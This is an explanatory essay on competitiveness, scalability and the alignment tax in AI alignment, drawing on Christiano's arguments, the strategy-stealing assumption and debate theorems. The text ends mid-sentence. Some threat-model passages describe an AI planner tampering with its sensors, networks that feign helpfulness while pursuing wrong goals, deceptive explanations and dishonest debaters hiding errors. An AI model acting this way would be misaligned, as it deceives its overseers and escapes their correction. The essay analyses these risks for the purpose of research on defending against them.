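# Competitiveness and scalability as joint requirements for AI alignment techniques

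## What competitiveness and scalability mean

AI alignment is research on making AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend. An alignment technique is a method meant to do this. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and developers train the model on those judgments. Researchers have proposed many others, and they disagree about what a technique has to achieve before anyone should rely on it. One influential answer is that a technique should keep working as AI systems become more capable (scalability) and should put developers at little disadvantage compared with building the same system without it (competitiveness).

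The pairing of competitiveness and scalability owes most to Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In his usage, a system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. A travel assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is still aligned, but one that does so because its training rewarded commissions is misaligned, however competent the booking. Others use the term differently. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts called "AI alignment" and argues that a measure that helps with one can do harm by the standards of another. A claim that a technique is competitive or scalable therefore means little until one knows which kind of alignment the technique is supposed to achieve.

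### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should focus mostly on what he called prosaic AGI. This is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly what people can do, built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Alignment work that assumes AGI will be built this way is called prosaic alignment.

In 2016, the assumption that powerful AI would come from known methods was far from safe. Christiano claimed only a reasonable chance, above 10%, that it would hold, but his argument did not need more. If it did hold, researchers already knew roughly what they would have to align, and waiting would not teach them much. They could already write code that might, with enough computing power and tuning, produce a superhuman reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error to collect reward, but nobody could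 write code that would make such a learner act for its owner. Missing details about network architecture did not explain that gap, so learning them later would not close it. If AGI did turn out to need new ideas, it would probably still use many of the old techniques and inherit their problems.

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, thought the project was hopeless. They believed nobody could align such a system without first understanding intelligence far more deeply. Christiano replied that showing that a problem is unsolvable requires ruling out every possible solution, and that no argument so far had come close to doing so. He added that good evidence that the problem was unsolvable would still be useful, because the world would then know it had to rely on coordination.

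Ten years on, the first half of the bet looks good, because the leading systems are large neural networks trained with descendants of the methods of 2016. The second half is still undecided. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter that the field "definitely" needs better alignment techniques before it can be confident about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*).

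### The baseline and the two properties

If powerful AI resembles today's, we can compare an aligned system with something definite. Christiano's slides *Scalable AI control* (2017) describe two systems made from the same ingredients, a benchmark and its "aligned analog". The benchmark is an unaligned baseline, the system a developer could build without the alignment technique if they cared only about performance. Christiano wanted the analog to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and to remain so as the ingredients improve. The field has no single baseline because each kind of AI poses its own version of the problem. A method that matches one kind of reinforcement learner may not help with a system that works by searching through plans.

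A technique is competitive when the aligned system comes close enough to the baseline that developers lose little by using it. Christiano set a stricter standard in a list of criteria from February 2017. Ideally, the aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. Developers would not need much more data or computation, or special engineering for each application, and would not have to give up any method they would otherwise have used. He accepted some overhead, provided that its share of total resources shrinks towards zero as systems grow more powerful.

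A technique is scalable if it works just as well when the underlying learning system becomes much more capable. Christiano's *Scalable AI control*, an essay on Arbital, a site for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, points out that AI can advance in more than one way, so a claim of scalability has to specify which kind of progress the technique is meant to handle. The essay, which uses "control" to mean roughly what "alignment" means here, focuses on simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better optimization. For reinforcement learning, one can imagine the extreme case of a learner that always finds the output with the highest possible reward, and ask whether the technique still works.

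A scalable technique can still take extra effort. Christiano would have been content with one that made each future system 1% harder to deploy. He objected to techniques that will keep up with more capable systems only if someone later has a new insight. MIRI's researchers doubted prosaic methods but asked for much the same thing. Taylor et al. (2016) wrote that solutions must apply to systems far more capable than existing ones, and they considered a solution unsatisfactory if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover.

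Hand-written reward functions are competitive but do not scale. Suppose a programmer wants a robot to tidy a room and gives it a point for each piece of rubbish it drops in the bin. The rule takes minutes to write and does not reduce performance, and a weak robot will learn to tidy. A more capable one may learn to tip the bin out and fill it again, because earning points matches tidying the room only while the robot has few options.

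A method can also scale without being competitive. Christiano jokes that avoiding an unsafe AI is easy, since one can build a spreadsheet instead. No advance in machine learning will make the spreadsheet unsafe, so the method scales perfectly in a rather empty sense, but it gives up nearly everything people wanted the AI for.

Suppose a firm has an expert read and approve every action of its AI system before the system carries it out. This technique is neither competitive nor scalable. It slows the system greatly from the first day, because the system can work no faster than the expert reads. The protection also weakens with time. Christiano's essay gives the example of a world-class AI party planner that depends on its user for reward. Once the planner knows more about parties than the user does, training pushes it towards the plan that looks good to the user, which may not be a good one.

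Another of Christiano's examples is harder to classify. Suppose a car is trained to copy a human driver and drives acceptably. However good the learning becomes, the car will never drive much better than a person. It will even copy the few hundred milliseconds a person takes to react to brake lights, a delay it doesn't need. Christiano called this technique unscalable, but in the terms used above it has lost its competitiveness, because the car has fallen behind other cars without becoming less safe. His definition combined the two properties because he defined the whole problem as a gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other values, and a system that is safe but less capable than its competitors leaves that gap open. It is clearer to keep the properties separate, and to treat competitiveness as relative to a baseline, since a technique can be competitive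 against this year's baseline but not next year's.

"Scalable" has two other common meanings that cause confusion. In business, a product scales if it can serve many more customers, and in engineering, a training method scales if it runs on many more chips. A safety filter might scale in both senses and still fail against a more capable model. The related term "scalable oversight" refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually with AI assistance. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as assessing AI on tasks "where human evaluation is limited by expertise, cost, or time". The term names a goal, and each oversight method must still be shown to be scalable in the sense of holding up when the system being judged is far stronger.

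### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, which some papers call the "safety tax", is how much worse the aligned system performs than the unaligned baseline, or how much more money or time it requires. According to an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion takes place, the word "tax" can mislead because the burden may be developers' hours or computing power rather than a payment to anyone. In the entry's best case, there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. In its worst case, alignment removes all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The spreadsheet is close to this worst case.

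Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the underlying comparison before the term caught on, on an Arbital page that the EA Forum dates to 22 February 2017. He asked readers to imagine two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky held that the careful project would normally need at least 50% or two years more time, whichever is less. He argued mostly by analogy: rockets would be far cheaper if it didn't matter whether they exploded, and NASA has produced almost bug-free code at, by his figure, 100 times the usual cost per line. These comparisons make it likely that strict safety demands require extra time or money, but they don't establish how much for AI, and Yudkowsky offered his 50% as a sensible working premise.

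The earliest use of "alignment tax" recorded in Wiktionary is from a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap in competence between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and the AI he could otherwise have, whereas Yudkowsky had measured the cost in months and years. Wiktionary's later examples include Anthropic and OpenAI papers from 2021 and 2022 that apply the phrase to language models. OpenAI's concern is with unaligned models that are more capable at particular tasks. A 2023 paper quoted there describes the opposite effect, a "safety dividend", on the theory that more rational systems will be both safer and more capable. How to measure these different costs, and whether they can be added together, is a separate question.

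Christiano's talk also described two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it, and much of the later argument follows this split. To pay it, a company might accept a delay or a weaker product, or governments might get all the companies to accept it together. A newsletter summary posted under *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's note on the talk, accordingly treats part of AI policy as work on society's ability to pay. To reduce the tax, researchers can improve algorithms that are already easy to align until they match the rest, or find aligned versions of the algorithms that everyone already uses. Prosaic alignment mostly follows the second route, and success on either would produce a competitive technique.

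### Security, the third criterion

In February 2017, Christiano wrote that alignment techniques should be secure as well as competitive and scalable, meaning that they should work even in the least convenient world, as if nature were an adversary. Unlike scalability, which concerns stronger learners, security concerns worse situations, such as an odd input or a deliberate attack that testing did not turn up. A technique could be competitive and keep working in ordinary use as models improve, yet still leave a few inputs on which the system acts against its users.

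Christiano accepted that AI systems would sometimes fail, but hoped they would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. This standard is demanding because it requires an argument as well as good test results, since tests mostly cover ordinary conditions. Christiano thought the strictness was useful in itself, because it is easy to look at an uncertain future and decide that a method will probably be fine. He also thought AI progress might become too fast for people to learn by trial and error.

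The standard may be unnecessary. AI systems might turn out robust enough never to fail catastrophically, even if nobody could have proved it beforehand, and years of security work would then have gone into a guarantee nobody needed. Christiano conceded that his criteria might be impossible to meet, but he saw no fundamental obstacle yet and thought people should understand exactly what any such obstacle was before they settled for less.

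### Where opinions divide

Christiano takes the strictest of five positions. He holds that researchers should aim for techniques that are fully competitive and scalable, because anything less gives developers a reason to skimp on alignment or fails later. A more relaxed view accepts an alignment tax as long as it is limited and measurable.

Others question how much an aligned AI needs to do. If safety matters for only one limited task, the technique doesn't need to compete in every market. The usual candidate is a pivotal act, in which the first group with powerful AI uses it to stop others from building dangerous AI. A related view is that the technique only needs to work for an automated alignment researcher, an AI that does alignment research about as well as a human expert and can take over the harder cases. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly optimistic about this for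 empirical work, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. It is less optimistic about conceptual work, which people can evaluate mostly just by thinking about it. The fifth position is to rely on regulation or agreements that make every developer bear the burden of alignment, rather than to change the techniques.

Which of these is most attractive depends partly on the size of the alignment tax. If the tax is already close to zero, requiring competitiveness sacrifices little and the alternatives lose much of their appeal. People also disagree about what the commercial success of RLHF shows. Some take it as a sign that alignment techniques can keep pace with AI, while others think it shows only that RLHF makes better products today. Requiring competitiveness could also increase risk. Developers gladly adopt a safety method that makes the model more useful, but the added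 usefulness is a capability externality, an increase in general AI capability as a by-product of safety research, and it may bring dangerous systems closer.

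## The case for demanding both in full

Christiano set a strict standard even though he guessed that doing nothing about alignment would probably turn out fine. He thought that by the time people could build AI that does much at all, they would be good at building AI that does what they want. He worked on the less fortunate possibilities because work could make a difference there. He pointed out that an engineer designing safety features for a future car gets nowhere by assuming the finished car will include every reasonable precaution. His two demands are rules for choosing research, and the reasons he gave for them in 2017 mostly concern how researchers fool themselves and how competing developers behave.

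### Why a technique should be competitive

Researchers can often tell whether a technique is plausibly competitive, but they can rarely tell how far an uncompetitive one will fall behind. Suppose a proposal keeps an AI system safe only if developers never let it plan more than a few steps ahead. The proposal is clearly not competitive in general, since some developers will want longer plans. The restriction could reduce the system's usefulness by 2% or by nearly all of it, depending on how much planning matters in systems that nobody has built, and someone who likes the proposal will be tempted to underestimate the loss. Christiano thought researchers would find it easier to stay honest if they ruled out such restrictions from the start, because they would then have no loss to estimate.

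The same uncertainty led him to want techniques that work with a very wide range of AI methods. Researchers can't test a technique on a method that doesn't exist yet, but a technique that works with every method they can foresee is more likely to work with the next one.

Christiano's other argument is that if alignment makes AI less efficient, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe, or from someone who prefers unaligned AI. His slides list the consequences: developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, unaligned AI gains influence, and people face a legal and political problem. Regulation could make every developer accept the loss of efficiency. Christiano considered such rules hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, since a less careful rival may overtake a country that holds back its own industry.

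He did expect society to give up something for alignment. According to the slides, the difficulty of the political problem depends on how close researchers get to the benchmark. Cutting the alignment tax from 50% to 10% would therefore help a good deal, even though 10% still misses the target. This means the argument from rivals supports partial credit for techniques that come close, unlike the argument from wishful thinking, which supports a strict pass mark.

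Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of two countries racing to build AGI. Both governments know the danger, but neither will accept a weaker AI than the other has. If a competitive alignment technique exists, both can use it, and their systems might then help them negotiate a treaty and gain time to solve the deeper problems. In a worse outcome, they go to war and the winner sets up a world government, but people still control it. If the technique were uncompetitive, neither government would have a reason to stay safe. Zhu acknowledges that the aim is only a tool that stays under its operators' control, which would not by itself prevent nuclear war or dictatorship.

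People also could not easily change their minds later. In December 2021, Christiano told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who distrust it have no comparable alternative. He imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. If those systems turned out to want the wrong things, they could stop anyone from taking the work back.

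### Why it should be scalable

A method that relies on users' feedback, as the party planner does, will presumably fail as AI improves. Nobody can say which model it will first fail with, and here too a hopeful researcher will assume that the failure is far off. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano described the focus on scalability as the main difference between alignment and other AI research. He expected the wider field to adopt the same goal eventually, and alignment would then no longer need to be a separate subject.

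The failure could also come quickly. Christiano told Filan that he expected one to five years to pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He reasoned from the cost of a given AI capability, which was then halving roughly every year. This matters little while AI does little of the world's work. Once AI systems can stand in for researchers, running twice as many of them is more like doubling the research workforce, which speeds up further AI progress. He thought Yudkowsky would put the interval closer to a month. Either interval would leave little time to notice that a technique has stopped working, find a new idea and test it.

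Christiano argued that anyone who thinks the problem can wait because future researchers will have better tools and far more computing power should be able to explain how the extra computing power will help. If nobody can explain this, the belief is unsupported. A precise enough explanation would amount to a scalable technique, perhaps one that needs some continuing human effort.

### How the two demands depend on each other

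A technique that does not scale tends to become uncompetitive. Suppose a developer develops a new generation of AI every twelve months, and each generation breaks the alignment technique in a way that takes three months to repair. The developer can release each generation three months late or release it without the repair. If generations arrive every four months, the repair takes up most of the time between them. If they arrive every two months, the repairs never catch up, and the developer has to choose between an aligned system several generations old and a current, unaligned one.

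Even if an uncompetitive technique would work at any level of capability, developers under pressure will drop it long before they reach the level at which its scalability would have mattered.

Neither step is logically necessary. Companies buy antivirus software, for example, even though it needs constant updates. Christiano conceded that continuing repairs would be acceptable if they stayed modest compared with what developers spend on making AI more capable, but he doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether they would. The case for making both demands is therefore strongest if AI progress is fast and each repair needs a new insight, and fairly weak if progress is slow and repairs are routine.

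### A cost that shrinks in proportion

Christiano's condition that alignment's share of resources shrink towards zero means that the resources it uses must grow sublinearly, or more slowly than total resources. He counted both alignment research and the extra computation needed to run the aligned system towards that share.

Let *R* be total resources as a multiple of today's, and suppose alignment takes 20% of them today. If the cost of alignment grows as *R* to the power *k*, then

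share spent on alignment = 20% × *R*^(*k* − 1)

The share falls if *k* is below 1, stays at 20% if *k* is exactly 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Suppose a developer spends 100 units today, 20 of them on alignment, and later spends 1,000 times as much:

| Power *k* | Growth in alignment cost | Alignment's part of 100,000 units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 251 times | about 5,000 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times | 20,000 | 20% |
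| 1.2 | 3,981 times | about 80,000 | 80% |

Even in the best of these cases, the developer spends 251 times as much on alignment as before, so the condition does not require alignment to become cheap in absolute terms. In the worst case, alignment would take up the entire budget once resources reached about 3,100 times today's level. In December 2022, Christiano guessed that developers would put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. On that estimate, a developer might tolerate a 20% share, but not 80%.

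The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. After one doubling of resources, the shares would be about 17%, 20% and 23%, and a developer with noisy accounts could easily mistake one for another. This illustrates why Christiano distrusted reassuring forecasts. It is also a problem for his own condition, since a few years of data may not be enough to tell whether a technique meets it.

Over any period that developers plan for, a small constant burden may be better than a large one that shrinks. Christiano was earlier content with a steady 1% burden, which is linear and so fails the later condition. Yet it is far lighter than the burden of the sublinear technique in the table, which would not fall to 1% until resources had grown about 3.2 million times.

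In a debate about his programme, Christiano wrote that aligned systems might need 1,000% more work, or 10%, or 0.1%, and that he saw no reason to think the answer was obvious. He had not seen a strong argument that the overhead must be linear, and he guessed that it was sublinear. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the programme, expected more overhead. Dai argued that an aligned AI needs something complicated at its core, such as a human controller or a process for working out what people value, and that developers have to design it, maintain it and defend it against attack. Every upgrade also risks losing the alignment. This overhead recurs with each new version, so it is the kind most likely to grow in step with AI.

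The hardest case Christiano acknowledged was translation. An unaligned system could learn to predict how people rate translations and then search for the one with the highest predicted rating. His preferred safe methods depend on people breaking a task into steps they can check, and a good translator can't explain most of what makes one sentence sound better than another. He said this might be an insurmountable obstacle to his most ambitious goal. Researchers have since tried to prove that the overhead of particular methods stays small.

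### The unaligned benchmark

To keep the standard concrete, Christiano liked to start from a particular algorithm that might become powerful and unsafe, work out how it could cause trouble, and look for a safe variant that is nearly as good. In March 2018 he described one such benchmark, a model-based reinforcement learner, which learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.

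Developers train several parts of the system at the same time. One network predicts what the system will observe after each action. Another learns to score sequences of actions and predicted observations from scores that people gave to earlier examples. The remaining networks propose promising actions and estimate how well things are going. They improve by roughly the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. The system searches ahead through many possible continuations, and the networks learn to predict what the search will find. Christiano thought such a system could decisively outcompete people if its networks were powerful enough.

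The system could go wrong because it searches for plans that people will score highly, and people see only what its sensors show. As the plans become too complicated to follow step by step, people can judge them only by their apparent results. At best, they can tell whether humans seem to be in control and whether the world looks good on a screen, which may both be true even if humans have lost control or the outcome is bad. Tampering with the sensors is often easier than improving the world, and it can be very hard to spot. For example, the system might help an outside attacker who then corrupts a camera. Since the search picks whatever scores best, it will tend to find such plans if they exist.

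The networks may also learn the wrong goal while performing well in training. What people want is complicated, and a mixture of rough rules may be easier to learn. As training continues, a network with somewhat wrong goals can earn high scores by learning that appearing helpful serves those goals. Its behaviour would give no warning until it met a situation in which helping no longer served them. Many copies might meet that situation at once, which is why Christiano worried about a massive failure across many systems.

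The safe variant keeps the powerful learning but changes who judges the agent. In Christiano's outline, an expert trains a weak agent, and the two then work together and think for longer to find better decisions. The pair trains a somewhat stronger agent, and the process repeats. Zhu explains that each new agent should be stronger than the last but weaker than the team that judges it, so that the team can recognise a harmful plan. The team also asks the agent why it acted as it did, and penalises it severely if an answer reveals an attempt to deceive.

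Thorough checks take a long time, so the team makes them rarely and at random, which might keep the method competitive. If a check takes a full day and a decision takes one second, checking one decision in 8.64 million adds only 1% to the total time. But a single disastrous act would then almost certainly go unchecked, so the method depends on training that makes the agent behave well even when nobody is looking. Zhu admits there is no guarantee that the agent's explanations will match what it is really thinking.

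A benchmark can also go out of date. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano answered a critic who argued that a researcher with his approach in an earlier era would have worked on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and that the results would be of little use now. Christiano thought that research would have been a reasonable bet. He believed even a 10% chance that such programs would scale far past human ability was enough to justify the work, and he considered that estimate pessimistic for the time. He added that more abstract research also makes assumptions about future AI, and that those looked at least as doubtful. His 2018 benchmark has lasted better than expert systems did. Today's leading models are not built around AlphaZero's kind of search, but developers still train them on human judgments of their outputs, so there is still a danger of rewarding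 outputs that merely look good.

### Whether matching rivals is enough

Even if researchers make aligned AI as capable as any other AI, some people will still build unaligned systems. Christiano needed a reason to think that the aligned side could compete with them, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent. They would gain flexible influence, such as money or security, which is useful for almost any purpose.

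The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. In the AI version, people who control 99% of the world's resources can think of themselves as 99 groups, each as large as a rival that controls 1%. If every group can do as well as the rival, people will end up with about 99% of the influence. To compare systems with different final goals, Christiano proposed measuring them on the intermediate goals that nearly all values share.

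Christiano applied the idea much more broadly than the theorems behind it do. They cover a very specific kind of game, or assume that the group is a certain size and already knows the other players' strategies. Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption might fail. The clearest is war, since an unaligned AI could spread a pandemic or ruin the food supply, which would hurt people far more than machines. Two others are that people find it hard to act together and don't fully know what they want.

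Dai also objected that an AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes will defer to the user's mistakes, and may be unable to copy a strategy that the user can't understand. Christiano replied that he had broad wishes in mind. The user would ask the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, rather than to start a car company. Dai suspected him of assuming narrow wishes when he argued that the AI would be safe, and broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano said that narrow wishes applied to individual steps of training, while the finished system could draw on the judgment of smarter AI. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the approach still depends heavily on the AI's understanding of what its user would want after careful thought.

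Some values may themselves be a handicap. A rival that cares only about expanding can burn everything it captures to expand faster. People who want to live on those resources, or keep anything beautiful, can't copy that strategy without giving up what they were competing for.

If the assumption fails badly, matching unaligned AI will not be enough. Aligned AI would have to be better than its rivals, or people would have to agree to limit the competition. The need for an agreement would somewhat weaken the case for the strict standard. Fully competitive techniques are appealing in large part because a developer can adopt them without waiting for anyone's agreement, but if the world needs an agreement anyway, it could include a modest alignment tax. A smaller tax would still make the agreement easier to reach.

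### Does the strict standard help research?

The standard's greatest strength is that it gives people who disagree something definite to argue about. Christiano contrasted it with MIRI's approach, which starts from a long-term vision of how advanced AI might be aligned and looks for the problems that must be solved to achieve it. Researchers who find the vision implausible have no agreed way to settle whether it is, and even great progress on the problems would not reassure them. With a named benchmark, a critic can point to a failure in the proposed safe version or show that it is slower.

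The standard can also lead researchers to reject useful work. A technique that adds 10% overhead and works for only the next three generations of AI would fail both demands, yet those generations may help researchers find a better one. Christiano's arguments show that people will underestimate the technique's overhead and overestimate how long it will last. That is a reason to measure both and leave a margin, but it doesn't make the technique worthless.

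In practice, Christiano did not apply the standard to everything. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he said there was a reasonable chance that people would fail at alignment by doing a poor job at the critical time, even if the problem was not especially hard. He thought the best remedy was for strong teams to apply the best available methods to the latest models, and he had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to get such an effort going. He left OpenAI largely to return to more theoretical work. This division of labour makes sense because the strict standard is a good guide for long-range research, where little else keeps optimism in check, but a poor one for deciding which protections a developer should use this year.

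Dai had a more basic doubt, about Christiano's expectation that technical problems are either solvable or impossible for a clear reason, as they usually are in theoretical computer science, Christiano's original field. In statistics, for example, researchers can prove guarantees about how a model will perform on new data that resembles its training data, and can explain exactly why they can't prove the same guarantees when the new data is recognisably different. Christiano therefore planned to alternate between proposing solutions and looking for fundamental obstacles. Dai thought alignment would probably offer neither a solution nor a fundamental obstacle. Efficient aligned AIs almost certainly could exist, so no theorem will rule them out, but building them may take far more time and money for many messy reasons. In that case a researcher could pursue the strict standard for decades without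 finding a solution or learning why there isn't one.

Christiano answered that he didn't need a theorem about all possible AI. For each line of AI research, he wanted either a general recipe for turning its products into aligned systems with sublinear overhead, or a demonstration that no such recipe exists. Even a demonstration for one line of research could persuade people to treat that line with care. Dai objected that two methods might each have a recipe while a system that combines them has none. Christiano accepted this and proposed handling individual methods first, then the combinations developers seemed likely to use. This is practical, but new combinations may keep requiring new alignment work, which the demand for scalability was supposed to avoid.

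Christiano was more hopeful than most of his colleagues that the standard could be met. In 2017 he gave his basic strategy, in which people and AI agents jointly train stronger agents, a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for advanced systems that learn by trial and error without a model of the world. Zhu wrote a year later that the programme was "not very close" to completion. Among other things, it still needed ways to understand what goes on inside neural networks and to guarantee good behaviour in the worst case, both major open problems for machine learning as a whole. By 2021, Christiano put the odds at about even that researchers could find an algorithm that looks on paper like it should align powerful machine-learning systems. He said the rough consensus among his colleagues was that this didn't sound likely, but that they were excited for him to try.

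## Attempts to prove a method both cheap and scalable

In 2021, Christiano gave even odds of finding an alignment algorithm that works on paper. Nobody has found one yet, but two lines of research have produced theorems about parts of what such an algorithm would need. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In the other, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) try to use a neural network's internal structure to work out how often it will misbehave. Both lines compare how much computation a safe method needs with how much some rival needs, so researchers can prove or refute claims about the computation required.

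### Debate and the cost of honesty

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for people to answer. The judge can't follow the whole argument, but the debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement until it is about a single step that the judge understands. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, training the debaters to win should also train them to be honest.

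A theorem supported the idea by showing that, with the best possible play, a judge who does only polynomial work can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps only after an exponential number of steps. Researchers later extended the result to a still larger class by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent about earlier statements. In principle, a judge could supervise an argument far too long for anyone to read.

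Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (2020), by Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano, describes what can go wrong without it. In debates they ran on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. To defend a wrong answer, the debater asserts a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway, then builds on it and repeats the process. After many rounds the argument rests on several false claims, and neither debater knows which ones they are.

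Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater argues that the number has smaller prime factors, because a reliable mathematical test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims first that there is no prime factor below *X*, and second that there is none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can object to the honest proof in the same words, saying that some step must be wrong but it is hard to say which. A judge could probably see through this trick because factoring is well known to be harder than testing whether a number is prime, but the physics arguments offered no such clue.

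This is a failure of competitiveness between the two debaters. According to an AISI summary, the dishonest side has an efficient strategy that forces the honest side to solve a hard problem. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is wrong. An honest debater who checks 1,000 steps at random will find the error 0.1% of the time. Checking all million would work, but if the debaters can do that, they could write out their arguments in full for an automated checker and wouldn't need a debate.

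The judge can't distrust arguments for being long either, because honest ones often are. In two of the honest physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano had written out about 30 steps and were less than halfway through. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

They concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only answers in MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a complete proof short enough to write out and for a judge to check. That excludes a lot of useful knowledge. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something because of long experience, but unable to give a layperson an argument for it in any reasonable time. An unaligned system could act on such knowledge, but a system that people trust only when debate can verify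 its answers could not. Christiano saw the same difficulty in translation.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2023) set out to limit the computation that honesty requires. Under their definition, the honest debater must be able to win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work may grow only in proportion to the size of the problem, and preferably more slowly. They model human judgment as an oracle that answers one query at a time, and the number of queries must grow more slowly than the problem, ideally staying constant.

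The guarantee is that an honest debater arguing for the correct answer, whether yes or no, persuades the judge with a probability above one half, whatever the opponent does. When the computation involves no randomness, the honest debater always wins.

As a simple example, suppose an answer depends on a calculation with a million steps, each of which a person could check. One debater writes out the whole calculation, the other points to a step, and the judge checks only that step. If the first debater is honest, every step is correct, so even an opponent with unlimited computing power has no error to find. If the second debater is honest, it repeats the calculation and points to the first step that differs. In both cases, the honest debater does about a million steps of work and the judge does one.

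The obfuscated argument does no harm here because the honest debater can check everything. Relying on this ability is also the protocol's main limitation, since the debater must be able to carry out the complete argument in steps that people can judge. The theorem therefore gives the judge an efficient way to check arguments the debater can already carry out in full, but not a way to recover an expert's unexplained intuition.

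"Polynomial" is also a loose definition of "efficient". Suppose an unaligned model uses learned shortcuts to answer a question of size *n* in about *n* steps, while the version people can check takes *n*³. Both are polynomial, but at *n* = 1,000 the first takes a thousand steps and the second a billion. No developer would call that competitive, and the overhead gets worse as problems grow, whereas Christiano's condition is that alignment's share of resources should shrink.

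The theorem therefore captures a strong form of scalability, because the same judge suffices even if the opponent becomes arbitrarily more capable. It captures competitiveness only between an honest debater and a dishonest one. Competitiveness with an AI that never has to explain itself is an assumption that holds only if reasoning in steps people can check is nearly as efficient as reasoning in whatever way works best.

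### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers tried to let debaters use arguments too large to write out. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and argues that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

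In the RSA-2048 example, the honest estimator knows that the prover's two claims can't both be true, but not which one is false, so it can give each a probability of 50%. The prover then has to show that one of these figures is too high or too low. A prover who can't factor the number can't do this. One who can factor it might show that the first figure is too low, but the estimator would then have to lower the second, and the argument would still fail. The estimator can defeat the argument without finding the flaw, because it only has to be about as well informed as the prover.

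The difficulty now falls on honest provers. Suppose a true claim follows from 1,000 correct steps, and a dishonest estimator gives each a 99.9% probability of being correct. If the steps are independent, these estimates give the whole argument a probability of only about 37%. Each estimate is off by just a tenth of a percentage point, an error that is very hard to prove in a debate. The theorem therefore needs a stability assumption, roughly that a true claim has some supporting argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. With that assumption, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to a dishonest opponent's.

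If the assumption fails, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, but an honest prover may lose with a correct one. The judge would then reject some good answers rather than accept bad ones, which would be an alignment tax. Its size would depend on how many important decisions have stable arguments, and Barnes and Christiano believed in 2020 that many do not.

Later work examines what else debate requires. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the human input needed for reliable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater who follows the rules can still reveal information the developers didn't want disclosed, since the transcript contains more than the answer. It also notes that inferring an honest AI from success in debate requires further assumptions about training and deployment. The theorems show that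 honest debaters can win, but a developer would also have to train models that debate well enough to do so.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's researchers start from a different problem, which is how to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a developer has a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. The developer could train the model to make catastrophes rarer while a second process searches for the kinds of inputs that make them more common. Both processes require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The usual way to get one is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but if they are rare enough, the count is almost always zero and doesn't show whether they have become more or less likely.

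The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, gives an example of how knowledge of a system's structure could help. A detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent of each other. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore

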